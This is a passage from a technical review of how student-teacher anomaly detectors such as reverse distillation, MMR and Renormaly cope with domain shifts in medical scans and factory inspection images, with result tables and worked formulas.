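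|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, three hospitals | Two other hospitals | 0.600 | 0.563 | 0.724 |
| Brain scans showing the skull | Brain scans without the skull | 0.986 | 0.437 | 0.790 |
| Retinal photographs | Another retinal dataset | 0.924 | 0.587 | 0.732 |
| Skin lesions | Another skin dataset | 0.851 | 0.619 | 0.708 |
| Waterbirds, land background | Water background | 0.559 | 0.536 | 0.740 |
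| MVTec AD | Altered background | 0.985 | 0.568 | 0.876 |

Reverse distillation's performance drops most on the datasets where it did well before the shift. On Camelyon17 and Waterbirds it was already close to chance, so its loss of only 2 to 4 points there doesn't show that it is robust.

The Camelyon17 figures also disagree with those of Carvalho and colleagues, who measured between 0.78 and 0.87 on their training hospitals. Both groups trained reverse distillation on healthy tissue from three hospitals, yet their results differ by about 20 points before any shift, so the training settings or the choice of patches must matter a great deal. Both groups measured lower scores at new hospitals, and that drop is safer to rely on than either paper's absolute figures.

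Detection fails more completely on the brain scans. Every original image includes the skull, visible as a bright curve around the brain, while the shifted images show the brain alone. Mirzaei and colleagues suggest that a detector may learn the skull as a mark of normality and then flag every image without one. That would explain false alarms but not an AUROC of 0.437, which means healthy brains tend to score higher than brains with tumours. The shift must also have changed the order of the scores, perhaps because the two datasets differ in more than the skull.

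GNL did about as well as reverse distillation. Over all 12 pairs, its average AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.582 under shift, and reverse distillation's fell from 0.783 to 0.576. GNL reached only 0.487 on the brain scans, where the shift was the removal of the skull. Its usual greyscale conversion and colour changes don't resemble that shift.

The new detector needs no site labels. It creates artificial anomalies by distorting the part of each normal image that most affects a pretrained classifier's output, and leaves the rest unchanged. An artificial anomaly therefore has the same style as the normal image it came from, which removes the shortcut. The student learns to match the teacher on normal images and to differ from it on the artificial anomalies. Mild alterations such as colour changes, applied to both kinds of image, teach it to ignore style.

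This detector averaged 0.883 on the original images and 0.766 on the shifted ones. The artificial anomalies seem to account for much of the improvement. A version trained only on mildly altered normal images, with an ordinary student-teacher loss, scored 0.542 on the shifted brain scans. Adding the artificial anomalies and the new losses raised this to 0.790. Like other detectors trained on synthetic defects, the method still depends on its artificial anomalies resembling real disease closely enough.

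Mirzaei and colleagues also replaced some of the training images with normal images in the shifted style, without labelling them. When these made up a fifth of the training set, GNL's AUROC on MVTec AD with altered backgrounds rose from 0.540 to 0.657, and the new detector's rose from 0.876 to 0.912. A modest number of normal images from the new site therefore helps, though most of GNL's drop in AUROC remains.

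### Retinal scans from one kind of scanner

Hospitals use optical coherence tomography (OCT) to image the layers of the retina. Each scan of an eye is a volume made up of many cross-sections, called B-scans. Aresta, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Retinal OCT Images With Deep Learning-Based Knowledge Distillation*, trained a reverse-distillation detector on 279 normal volumes. They tested it on 118 other normal volumes and 2,850 volumes from eyes with one of seven diseases. The test volumes came from different clinical studies than the training volumes.

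The design follows Deng and Li, except that its mismatch measure adds the distance between the two feature vectors to one minus their cosine, so the vectors' lengths also count. The detector scores each B-scan by summing the highest mismatch from each layer. The volume takes the score of its most anomalous B-scan, which suits a disease that may show in only a few B-scans.

The AUROC for whole volumes averaged 0.94 across the diseases. Aresta and colleagues then tested the same detector on two public datasets, where it scored individual B-scans. Its AUROC was 0.87 on 1,000 B-scans from the Kermany dataset and averaged 0.81 on 24 volumes from the RETOUCH dataset.

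The task changed along with the dataset, so the drop from 0.94 to 0.81 can't be attributed to the dataset alone. A large lesion anywhere in a volume is enough to give the whole volume a high score, while a single B-scan may contain only the lesion's edge. On RETOUCH, the detector did worst on the B-scans with the smallest lesions.

The RETOUCH test would also miss a domain shift that raised all of a volume's scores equally, because Aresta and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each volume, comparing B-scans with and without lesions from the same eye. The Kermany test compares different patients, so it is better evidence that the detector works on another dataset.

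They also set a threshold for each RETOUCH volume, using the labelled B-scans of the other 23. On average, 90% of the B-scans that the detector flagged contained a lesion, but only 55% of those it did not flag were free of one. A clinic could use such a detector to find B-scans worth examining, but could not safely skip the rest. Setting these thresholds also required lesion labels from the new dataset, which a threshold based on the original normal scans would not need.

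Some of the missed lesions result from the student copying the teacher too well. Large pockets of fluid look dark and noisy, much like the empty background in a normal scan. The student has learned to copy the teacher's output on that background, so it copies the output on the fluid too. The anomaly map then often highlights only the distorted tissue around the pocket.

All the scans in the study, including those from the public datasets, came from one type of device, the Heidelberg Engineering Spectralis. Aresta and colleagues point out that other devices differ in noise, resolution and field of view, and that their detector may not distinguish disease from image flaws. They expect the approach to work on other devices with fine-tuning or calibration, and note that OCT screening is commonly device-specific anyway. But they didn't test this, so the study shows only that reverse distillation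 can work on scans from other sources that use the same type of scanner.

The images for such a test exist in RETOUCH, which has scans from three devices: Spectralis, Cirrus and Topcon. Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues (2026) used scans from all three in *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection*. They trained their detector, which is not a student-teacher design, on normal Spectralis scans. It marked the lesions in RETOUCH with a Dice score of 0.242, where 1 would mean perfect overlap with the experts' markings. That score combines the three devices, so it doesn't show how much of the error comes from the two unfamiliar ones.

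Results from supervised networks suggest that the device matters. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) describes networks that learn to outline retinal lesions partly from experts' markings. When trained only on Spectralis scans, every method tested did worse on scans from other makers' devices, and the best reached a Dice score of 0.45. An anomaly detector has a different task, so it could be more or less sensitive to a change of device. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 149 studies, still lists generalization across medical centres among the field's key challenges.

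## Changed lighting, background and viewpoint in factories

In a factory, someone can change only the lighting and photograph the same parts again, whereas hospitals differ in many ways at once. Three datasets of real parts, AeBAD, RobustAD and MVTec AD 2, come close to isolating changes in this way. The change that harms detection most differs between AeBAD and RobustAD, possibly because their training images vary in different ways.

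### Engine blades, metal parts, packets and circuit boards

Inspectors view the blades inside an aircraft engine with an instrument inserted through a small hole, so the viewpoint and lighting depend on where the hole is. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces AeBAD, a dataset that imitates these conditions using real blades and full-size replicas. Its main part has 521 training images of single normal blades and 1,639 test images, 490 of them normal. The defects are impact damage, heat damage, small grooves along the edge and missing pieces.

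One group of test images repeats the training conditions, and the other three change the background, the lighting or the camera position. The training images already show blades of different sizes and positions against black, grey or blue backgrounds. The new camera positions mirror those used in training, so they show the blades from an unfamiliar side.

*Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) presents RobustAD, a dataset of 4,370 images of metal parts, piles of packets and printed circuit boards. The defects include dents in the metal, piles with too many or too few packets, and boards with missing components. The dataset has 16 shifted test sets of 100 to 420 images each, most of which change one thing. For the boards, the lighting set contains pictures taken in the morning, afternoon and evening, and the position set moves the board by up to 10%. For the packets, however, the background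 and the colour of the box change together.

The table shows the image AUROC of reverse distillation on both datasets. A dash means the dataset has no such test for that product.

| Change | Engine blades | Metal parts | Packets | Circuit boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.896 | 0.930 | 0.997 |
| Lighting | 0.855 | 0.968 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Shadows | – | – | 0.763 | 0.706 |
| White balance | – | – | – | 0.666 |
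| Background | 0.843 | 0.720 and 0.672 | 0.503 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.719 | – | – | – |
| Position | – | 0.874 | 0.749 (with rotation) | 0.480 |
| Rotation | – | 0.905 | – | 0.547 |
| Scale | – | 0.801 | 0.551 | – |

No single change is worst for every product. On blades, only the new viewpoint lowers AUROC. On metal parts, a new background lowers it by 18 to 22 points, while moving or turning the part has little or no effect. On packets, a new background reduces detection to about chance level. On circuit boards, every change lowers AUROC substantially, but four of the five shifted results have standard deviations of 9 to 15 points, so their order is unreliable.

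One explanation is that changing a property hurts detection most when that property was constant in the training images. The AeBAD training images have three background colours, and a further background does not lower the score. They show blades from many positions, but all on one side, and switching to the mirrored positions lowers the score by 10.5 points. RobustAD's training images come from a single unaltered setup, so detectors trained on them would be less likely to tolerate a new background. These results fit the explanation, but neither dataset includes a test that varies the training images.

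Lighting has the least consistent effect, with a loss of 42 points on circuit boards and a gain of 7 on metal parts. A new lamp can make a dent easier to see, which may explain the gain. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) presents a dataset with 120 pictures of each specimen, taken from several angles under ten kinds of lighting, and notes that they carry complementary information. The gain may also arise because the metal parts in the lighting set have more obvious defects, since RobustAD doesn't always show the same parts under every condition.

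Differences between datasets are even harder to interpret. Reverse distillation scores 0.985 on MVTec AD and 0.824 on AeBAD's unshifted test images, a gap of 16 points even though conditions did not change. *SPARC* (2026) warns that such gaps mix domain shift with differences in products, defects and general difficulty. The drop within AeBAD when the viewpoint changes is better evidence of the effect of a shift.

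### What the ranking measures leave out

On AeBAD, the new viewpoint lowers reverse distillation's image AUROC by 10.5 points but its region overlap by only 3.5, from 0.864 to 0.829. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives, because a single one can determine a good blade's image score.

Pixel AUROC on the circuit boards is even more misleading. It stays between 0.951 and 0.974 in all five shifted sets, so the detector seems almost unaffected, but image AUROC ranges from 0.480 to 0.706.

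Pemula and colleagues propose a summary measure, Average Relative Drop. Their published figures correspond to

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\; A_s - A_t)$$

where $A_s$ is the AUROC under source conditions, $A_t$ the AUROC on shifted set $t$, and $T$ the number of shifted sets. A set on which the detector improves counts as zero. For reverse distillation on metal parts, the drops are 0, 2.2, 0, 9.5, 17.6 and 22.4 points, which average 8.6. The average drop is 24.6 points for packets and 40.3 for circuit boards.

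Comparing detectors by their drop in AUROC favours those that start out weak. On packets, PatchCore starts at almost 1.0, so it has further to fall, and its average drop is larger than reverse distillation's (26.3 points against 24.6). But its average AUROC on the shifted images is still higher (0.737 against 0.684), so a factory would be better off with PatchCore.

GNL, which made reverse distillation more robust to synthetic changes in contrast and noise, gives mixed results on RobustAD. It scores 0.953 on packets with new shadows, where reverse distillation scores 0.763. But on circuit boards it scores 0.202 under new lighting and 0.118 with changed white balance. Both scores are far below chance, so the new conditions did more than hide the defects. The normal and defective boards probably differ in something else, perhaps the time of day they were photographed. GNL reaches 0.715 and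 0.831 on the same two sets when the images are 512 by 512 pixels instead of 256 by 256. Resolution matters more here than the choice between GNL and reverse distillation.

### Masked multi-scale reconstruction

Together with AeBAD, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published a detector meant to cope with it, masked multi-scale reconstruction (MMR). It is a student-teacher detector whose student has to work from an incomplete picture during training:

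1. Cut a normal image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and hide 40% of them at random.
2. Pass only the visible patches through the first part of the student, a vision Transformer.
3. Insert placeholder vectors where the hidden patches belong.
4. Turn the full grid of vectors into three feature maps with the same sizes as the teacher's.
5. Compare them with the features that the teacher, a WideResNet50, computes from the complete image.

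MMR uses the same loss as the one printed for reverse distillation. It does not mask any part of a new image. It sums the mismatch maps and takes the maximum as the image score.

To fill in a hidden patch, the student has to learn how the parts of a blade fit together. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that changing conditions affect these relationships less than they affect the appearance of the whole image. If a dim lamp darkens the blade, for example, the visible patches are dark too, and the student can use that to predict the hidden ones.

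The argument is weaker at inspection time, because the student then receives every patch, including any defect, and could copy the teacher there. MMR still picks out some tiny defects in the published anomaly maps, so training on incomplete images seems to discourage copying.

MMR's image AUROC on AeBAD is higher than reverse distillation's by 3.2 points under the training conditions, 0.1 with new backgrounds, 3.3 with new illumination and 8.0 with new viewpoints. Part of the viewpoint gain is therefore a general improvement on blades, and the rest is greater tolerance of new viewpoints. MMR's AUROC is still 5.7 points lower with new viewpoints than under the training conditions.

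AeBAD also includes videos of rotating discs with many blades. The 707 training frames come from four viewpoints and the 2,703 test frames from three others. MMR's average AUROC on these videos is 0.782, against 0.710 for reverse distillation. Its largest gain, 9.7 points, is on the video whose viewpoint is most like the training videos, which doesn't fit the idea that MMR helps mainly with unfamiliar views. On MVTec AD, where conditions stay the same, MMR scores 0.984 and reverse distillation 0.985.

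MMR differs from reverse distillation in its pretraining as well as its masking, because its Transformer has already learned to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs. Without this pretraining, its average AUROC on AeBAD falls from 0.847 to 0.751, below the 0.810 of reverse distillation. Masking during training on the blades also helps, with AUROC highest when a moderate share of the patches is hidden from the student and lower when none are. But a fair test of masking would give reverse distillation an equally well-pretrained student. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues retested detectors on AeBAD and RobustAD in 2026 and attribute most of the performance loss under domain shift to an outdated normal reference rather than to the features.

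### The same scenes under other lights

MVTec AD 2 isolates lighting better than AeBAD or RobustAD. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes eight inspection tasks with more than 8,000 high-resolution images, some of which show transparent or overlapping objects or very small defects. Each product appears under at least four lighting conditions: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources.

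One MVTec test set uses regular lighting, and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. A difference between a detector's scores on the two sets therefore can't come from different parts or defects. As *SuperADD* (2026) notes, the varied set mixes familiar and unfamiliar lighting, so it probably understates the effect of entirely unfamiliar lighting.

MVTec keeps the correct markings for both sets secret and scores submissions on its own server. One of the measures requires a yes-or-no decision for every pixel, so the threshold has to be in place beforehand. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked pixels that are defective) with recall (the share of defective pixels that the detector marks):

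$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels, and the detector marks 80 of them along with 120 normal pixels. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53. If a new lamp pushes 600 more normal pixels over the threshold, precision drops to 0.1 and F1 to 0.18, even though the detector still marks the same 80 defect pixels.

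The original comparison doesn't include STFPM. The most similar detector in it is EfficientAD, a student-teacher detector built for speed. According to *3D Anomaly Detection for Sensor-Based Industrial Inspection* (Fichtel, Timofte and Seuß, 2026), EfficientAD uses a lightweight network to describe image patches and takes about 2 milliseconds per image. The table gives F1 under regular lighting, then under mixed lighting, using the dataset paper's results as listed in *SuperAD*.

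| Product | Reverse distillation | RD++ | EfficientAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.008 / 0.001 |
| Fabric | 0.026 / 0.022 | 0.029 / 0.023 | 0.076 / 0.010 |
| Fruit jelly | 0.225 / 0.227 | 0.269 / 0.267 | 0.208 / 0.182 |
| Rice | 0.070 / 0.039 | 0.095 / 0.029 | 0.150 / 0.005 |
| Sheet metal | 0.413 / 0.392 | 0.409 / 0.377 | 0.093 / 0.038 |
| Vials | 0.280 / 0.283 | 0.282 / 0.228 | 0.305 / 0.265 |
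| Wall plugs | 0.019 / 0.008 | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.044 / 0.003 |
| Walnuts | 0.412 / 0.367 | 0.441 / 0.405 | 0.346 / 0.133 |
| Average | 0.181 / 0.167 | 0.192 / 0.167 | 0.154 / 0.080 |

Mixed lighting halves EfficientAD's average F1 but lowers reverse distillation's by only about 8%. RD++ loses its small lead. Reverse distillation looks robust partly because its F1 on cans, fabric and wall plugs is close to zero under either kind of lighting, which leaves little room for it to fall. Still, on the four products where it works best, its average F1 falls only from 0.333 to 0.317.

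The low scores under regular lighting are the bigger problem for anyone using these detectors. F1 doesn't show whether the cause is poor anomaly maps or badly placed thresholds. The maps must be at least part of the cause, because no detector in the original evaluation averages more than 60% on region overlap, which doesn't depend on a single threshold.

Newer detectors do much better. *SuperAD*, which compares DINOv2 features with those of 16 normal images per product, has an F1 of 0.478 under regular lighting and 0.432 under mixed lighting. *RoBiS* (2025), which simulates lighting changes during training, reaches 0.510 and 0.465. Both F1 scores fall by about 9% under mixed lighting, so simulated lighting doesn't obviously make *RoBiS* more robust. *SuperAD* had the advantage of tuning its thresholds on the public test images, which include labelled defects under every lighting condition.

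*SuperAD*'s F1 for classifying whole images rises from 0.702 to 0.744 under mixed lighting, but this doesn't prove that its decisions improve. F1 doesn't count defect-free parts that the detector correctly accepts. If six in ten test images had defects, a detector that flagged every image would score 0.75.

The kind of lighting change matters too. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports public test results by lighting condition for INP-Former, which also reconstructs a pretrained network's features. Overexposure raised the image AUROC of two versions by about 1 point, while another lighting change lowered it by 5.1 points in one version and 1.7 in the other. The version that lost less AUROC lost more region overlap (9.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the other version). These differences are noisy because each comparison uses one training run and 4 to 12 normal images per product and condition.

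These F1 scores don't measure how many good parts a factory would reject. Jie Deng cites MVTec AD 2 as an example of how fixed thresholds can fail when imaging conditions change, and recommends monitoring and, where necessary, recalibration. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) measures false alarms directly, though with synthetic noise. It sets an alarm using four known normal images of a product, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 20%. On the noisy MVTec AD images, the actual rate was 34.1%.

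### How closely do synthetic corruptions match?

Pemula and colleagues say that synthetic alterations often fail to capture the complexity of real changes. They tested reverse distillation on the real changes in RobustAD and on MVTec AD images with synthetic changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise. The area under the precision-recall curve fell by an average of 1.4 points with the synthetic changes, compared with 9.3 points with real changes in images of metal parts, 25.1 for packets and 43.7 for circuit boards.

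This measure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a detector has less room to fall on MVTec AD. Random scores would get about 0.73 there, since most test images are defective, but only about 0.4 on the shifted circuit boards. Even allowing for this, reverse distillation lost only about a twentieth of that room on the synthetic corruptions, compared with about three quarters on the boards.

Synthetic changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise leave every part of the object where it was, so they don't reproduce a moved board, a larger packet or a new viewpoint, which were among the most damaging changes in the real photographs. Real lighting changes also move highlights and shadows, whereas a brightness filter changes the whole picture in the same way. But real lighting changes aren't always more damaging than synthetic ones. In the benchmark of Cao, Zhu and Pang, synthetic brightness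 changes lowered reverse distillation's score by 2 points, while new lighting raised its score on both blades and metal parts.

Synthetic backgrounds cause a similarly wide range of losses. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaces the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures and reports losses of 1.7 to 16 points for several popular detectors. Mirzaei and colleagues measured a loss of almost 42 points for reverse distillation on altered backgrounds. The first set of losses may be smaller because the textured dataset is a drop-in replacement for MVTec AD, so its training images presumably have random backgrounds too, and a detector trained on them learns that the background varies. The real backgrounds in AeBAD and RobustAD produced results from a 2-point gain to a 43-point loss. A factory therefore can't predict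 its own loss from a synthetic test, and would do better to photograph some of its parts under the changes it expects.

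## Whether the features or the normal reference is at fault

Suppose a detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the lamp changes. Scratches may no longer show in the teacher's features, in which case no way of scoring those features will find them, and the factory needs a different teacher, camera or lamp. Or the scratches may still show, but the detector compares every nut with how good nuts looked under the old lamp. In that case, a few pictures of good nuts under the new lamp may fix the problem. An engineer can't tell from the drop in AUROC which problem the factory has. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues developed a test that partly separates the two, and a repair for the second, called Renormaly.

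Adding the same amount to every score would leave AUROC unchanged, but an outdated reference can lower it because a uniform change in the features can change the scores by different amounts and reorder them. Suppose a feature is 0 on good nuts and 3 on scratched ones, and the score is the distance from 0. A new lamp lowers the feature by 5 on every nut, to −5 on good nuts and −2 on scratched ones. The scores become 5 and 2, so AUROC drops from 1 to 0. Measuring the distance from −5 instead gives 0 and 3 again, because the feature still separates scratched nuts from good ones.

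### Splitting the loss

Let $A_s$ be the detector's AUROC on source images and $A_t$ its AUROC on shifted images, both with the old reference. $A_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the AUROC on shifted images after updating only the reference, using normal images made under the new conditions. Finally, $A_s^*$ and $A_t^*$ are the highest AUROCs that any score computed from the same features could reach. The loss then splits into three parts:

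$$A_s - A_t = (A_s^* - A_t^*) + (A_t^{\text{ref}} - A_t) + \bigl[(A_t^* - A_t^{\text{ref}}) - (A_s^* - A_s)\bigr]$$

The first part is information the features have lost, which no detector using them can recover. The second is what a new normal reference recovers. The third is the change in how far the detector falls short of the best possible score.

Suppose the best possible AUROC is 0.98 under the old lamp and 0.96 under the new one. The detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the lamp changes, and updating the reference raises it to 0.92. Of the 0.35 lost, the new reference recovers 0.32 and information loss accounts for 0.02. The remaining 0.01 is the increase in the detector's shortfall from the best possible score, from 0.03 under the old lamp to 0.04 with the updated reference.

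In practice, nobody knows $A_s^*$ or $A_t^*$, because finding the best score requires knowing how the features of defects are distributed. The second part needs only a few normal images and a labelled test set. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues report it as a share of the whole loss, the recovered fraction:

$$\phi = \frac{A_t^{\text{ref}} - A_t}{A_s - A_t}$$

In the example it is 0.32/0.35, or about 0.91. Since the updated detector can't beat the best possible score, the recovered fraction also limits the information loss:

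$$\text{information loss} \;\le\; (1-\phi)\,(A_s - A_t) \;+\; (A_s^* - A_s)$$

If $\phi$ is close to 1, the features have lost no more than the detector was already failing to use under source conditions. This is reassuring only if the detector was accurate on source images. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on source images although its features would allow 0.99. A new lamp could reduce the best possible AUROC to 0.70, and the detector could still return to 0.70 with a new reference. The recovered fraction would be 1 even though the best AUROC the features allow had fallen from 0.99 to 0.70.

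### Which shifts destroy information

If the change in conditions affects each image independently of its source features and of whether the part is defective, the shift can't raise the best possible AUROC. Any rule for flagging shifted images would work equally well on source images after applying random changes of the same kind to their features. If the shift applies the same reversible change to every image, it can also be undone, so the best possible AUROC stays the same.

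Information disappears when the change varies from image to image in a way that resembles a defect. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues work out the condition for features that follow bell curves. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features of normal images, $a$ the average change that a defect causes, and $\Sigma_n$ the covariance of the changes that the shift adds. The features lose nothing exactly when

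$$\Sigma_n \Sigma^{-1} a = 0$$

As in the bell-curve model of scores for corrupted images, only how much the shift varies from image to image matters, not its average size.

With several features, the best test measures them along the direction $\Sigma^{-1}a$, which can differ from the direction in which the defect moves them. Suppose a scratch raises one feature by 3 and leaves a second unchanged. On good nuts, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The best AUROC from the first feature alone is 0.98. Using both raises it to 0.9998, because the second feature helps to predict the first feature's harmless variation. If a flickering lamp adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 to the second feature, that feature becomes almost useless for this prediction, and the best AUROC drops to 0.985. If the two features were independent, the same flicker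 would not change the best AUROC.

Real changes can break the assumption behind these results. A lamp at a low angle may reveal a dent that the old lamp did not, which adds information to the features. The shift may also depend on the label, for instance if someone photographed the defective circuit boards at a different time of day from the good ones.

### Rebuilding only the reference

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues measured the recovered fraction for nearest-neighbour detectors on RobustAD. These detectors use stored features of normal patches as their reference, so updating the reference requires no training.

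They rebuilt the reference with 16 normal images from each shifted condition. The detector they tested on source images also received 16 extra normal images, so a larger reference alone couldn't explain the gain. They counted the shifted conditions, out of 16, in which a detector lost at least 5 points of AUROC.

| Pretrained network | Conditions counted | Mean loss (points) | Median recovered fraction | Conditions with at least half recovered |
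|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 9 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 9 |
| DINOv2 | 9 | 39.8 | 0.93 | 9 |
| CLIP | 11 | 45.2 | 0.99 | 11 |
| WideResNet50 | 11 | 41.2 | 0.93 | 10 |

This is strong evidence for these detectors on this dataset, because the losses are large and a new reference recovers most of them with all four networks. RobustAD also includes some shifts that vary from image to image, such as boards that move by different amounts and a lighting set that mixes three times of day.

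The case is weaker for AeBAD's engine blades. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.752 for PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector, under source conditions, about 0.74 with new backgrounds or lighting, and 0.601 from new viewpoints. The average over the four test sets is 4.2 points below the source score. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues found that adding four shifted normal images to PatchCore's reference raised its average from 0.711 to 0.731, recovering about half of that gap. Perhaps four pictures can't cover the new side of a blade from every angle. PatchCore is also poor at detecting blade defects even without a shift, so the limit on information loss isn't very informative here.

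The test did not include STFPM or reverse distillation. Its most relevant result is for WideResNet50, the usual teacher in reverse distillation. If that network's features still separate defects from good parts, a reverse-distillation detector that fails under the same conditions probably fails because its student or bottleneck is outdated, rather than because the teacher's features miss the defects. Adding stored patches cannot update a student, because what it has learned about normal images is spread through its weights. Updating those weights requires more training, which can also change how the student responds to defects. There is no comparable test for ResNet-18, STFPM's usual teacher.

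### Retraining students on a few normal images

Indirect evidence comes from GNL, by Cao, Zhu and Pang, and FiCo, by Chen and colleagues. Both extend reverse distillation to help the student cope with shifts that are absent from its training images. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues continued training each detector on one, two or four normal images from a new condition, along with rotated, shifted, flipped and grey copies, at a tenth of the original learning rate. They kept the pretrained teacher fixed.

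On RobustAD, four images raised GNL's AUROC from 0.713 to 0.858 and FiCo's from 0.689 to 0.866. A single image raised them by 10.6 and 14.1 points. The teacher didn't change, so its features must already have contained much of the information that the detectors had failed to use. The single image probably helped by showing the student how a good board looks in the evening, since a normal image contains little information about what a soldering fault looks like.

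These gains don't show how much of the loss came from the reference, because the averages include the three unshifted sets and there was no control in which GNL and FiCo trained on a few extra source images. Some loss probably remains, since ordinary reverse distillation scored between 0.896 and 0.997 on the three products under source conditions, and neither retrained detector reaches that range on average.

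Results for Renormaly on AeBAD show why the missing control matters. With four normal images from each test set, its AUROC rose by 4.0 points on new backgrounds, 4.4 on new lighting and 4.0 on new viewpoints. It also rose by 4.0 points on the unshifted set, from 0.852 to 0.892. The extra images evidently improve the reference for blades in general, so one can't attribute the whole gain on a shifted set to correcting the shift.

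### Finding the directions of a shift

Renormaly works on a student-teacher detector that differs from the two main designs. The teacher is DINOv3, a vision Transformer. The student is another Transformer that learns, much as in MMR, to predict the teacher's features from normal images with 40% of the patches hidden. Both networks stay fixed after training.

At each position, the correction computes the residual, which is the difference between the teacher's vector and the student's, and averages it over the training images. This average, $\mu$, is the reference. Residuals of normal images should lie close to $\mu$, and those of defects should lie further away.

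Before anyone has photographed a part under the new conditions, Renormaly estimates which directions a shift might take:

1. Take a normal source image and make altered copies. Seven alterations change brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading, and five replace the background.
2. Subtract the teacher's features for the original from its features for each copy. The part itself is the same in both, so the difference mainly reflects the alteration.
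3. Find the 16 directions that account for most of these differences for each kind of alteration, which gives up to 32 directions per layer.

If brightening one picture changes the teacher's vector from $(3,4)$ to $(5,4)$ and brightening another changes it from $(1,2)$ to $(2.9,2.1)$, the differences are $(2,0)$ and $(1.9,0.1)$. Their main direction is close to $(1,0)$.

### Capping instead of erasing

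The simplest correction would delete everything in the residual that lies along these directions, including any part of a scratch that does. Renormaly relies on the fact that a change of lamp affects nearly every position in the picture, while a scratch affects only a few.

For each direction, Renormaly takes the median size of the residual across the image, so that a few extreme positions have little influence. If this median exceeds the typical size on training images, Renormaly shrinks the residual at every position by the same factor. Suppose the typical size on training images is 1, and five positions on a scratched nut under a new lamp have the values $(4,4,4,4,12)$. The median is 4, so Renormaly divides everything by 4 and gets $(1,1,1,1,3)$. The residual at the scratch is still three times as large as in its surroundings. Under the usual lamp, the same nut might give $(1,1,1,1,9)$,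 which has a median of 1 and stays unchanged.

In the example, the lamp added 3 at every position, so subtracting 3 would have restored the 9, whereas dividing leaves only 3. But subtracting requires the size and sign of the shift, and Renormaly has no pictures from the new setup to estimate them from. A defect that covers more than half of the picture also raises the median, so the cap can shrink it as though it were a change of lamp.

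Capping did better than deleting in the ablations. The table shows image AUROC without any shifted normal images.

| Correction | AeBAD | RobustAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Random directions | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| Main directions from principal component analysis | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| Simulated shifts, deleted | 0.865 | 0.836 |
| Simulated shifts, capped | 0.876 | 0.854 |

Much of the benefit may come from limiting unusually large residuals in general rather than from using simulated changes to anticipate a particular change in lighting. Random directions already give about a third of the full gain. On RobustAD, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, comes within 0.4 points of the full method.

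### Re-centring on a few normal images

The simulated directions don't include a change of viewpoint, and the cap doesn't correct for one. Pictures of good parts from the new setup can help. Renormaly caps their residuals, averages them to get $m$, and then shifts the residuals of later images by the difference between $m$ and the old reference $\mu$.

Suppose again that the teacher's vector for a good nut changes from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$ under a new lamp while the student keeps producing $(3,4)$. The residual changes from zero to $(1,-1)$. Ignoring the cap, one good nut is enough to measure this residual, and subtracting it from the teacher's vector gives $(3,4)$, which matches the student's output. FiCo uses simulated images to train its student to add such a correction, while Renormaly measures the correction from a real image.

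One nut also has peculiarities of its own, such as a harmless mark. Subtracting its whole residual would treat that mark as part of the shift and make nuts without it look unusual. Renormaly therefore subtracts only a share $w$ of the difference:

$$w = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v/k}{\|m-\mu\|^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of normal images and $v$ is the total variance of their residuals. Both $v$ and the squared distance are summed over all positions. With one image, $v$ comes from the training images instead. The fraction $v/k$ is the squared distance expected from chance alone. If $v$ is 4 and the observed squared distance is 5, one image gives $w = 0.2$, because most of the difference could be chance. With four images, the squared distance expected from chance falls to 1, and $w$ rises to 0.8. This rule is called James–Stein shrinkage.

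With one normal image, this weighting gave an AUROC 1.7 points higher than full subtraction on both datasets. With four images, the advantage was 0.2 points on AeBAD and 0.5 on RobustAD, because an average of four images is less noisy. The earlier cap also matters less with more images. Omitting it lowered AUROC on RobustAD by 1.1 points with one image and by 0.1 with four.

Any differences between normal images must be harmless, so when Renormaly has at least two of these images, it also reduces later residuals along those differences by the same weight. This improved performance by up to 0.9 points.

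*SPARC* relies mainly on this last idea. It takes up to eight good parts from the new setup, finds the directions in which their features differ at each position, and removes those directions from the features of both the new images and the stored reference. The test covered seven detectors whose image scores depend on patch features, none of which was a student-teacher model. With eight normal images, image AUROC rose by at least 10 points for all seven on MVTec AD 2, but by only 0.6 to 5.2 points for five on AeBAD. On two datasets without a deliberate shift, the changes were small and mixed.

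In *SPARC*'s ablation, correcting only the mean could do harm, while in Renormaly's it achieved almost the full gain, with an AUROC of 0.913 on AeBAD with four images, compared with 0.917 for the full correction. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Renormaly corrects residuals and *SPARC* corrects the features themselves. Still, a factory can't assume that shifting the mean is safe for every detector.

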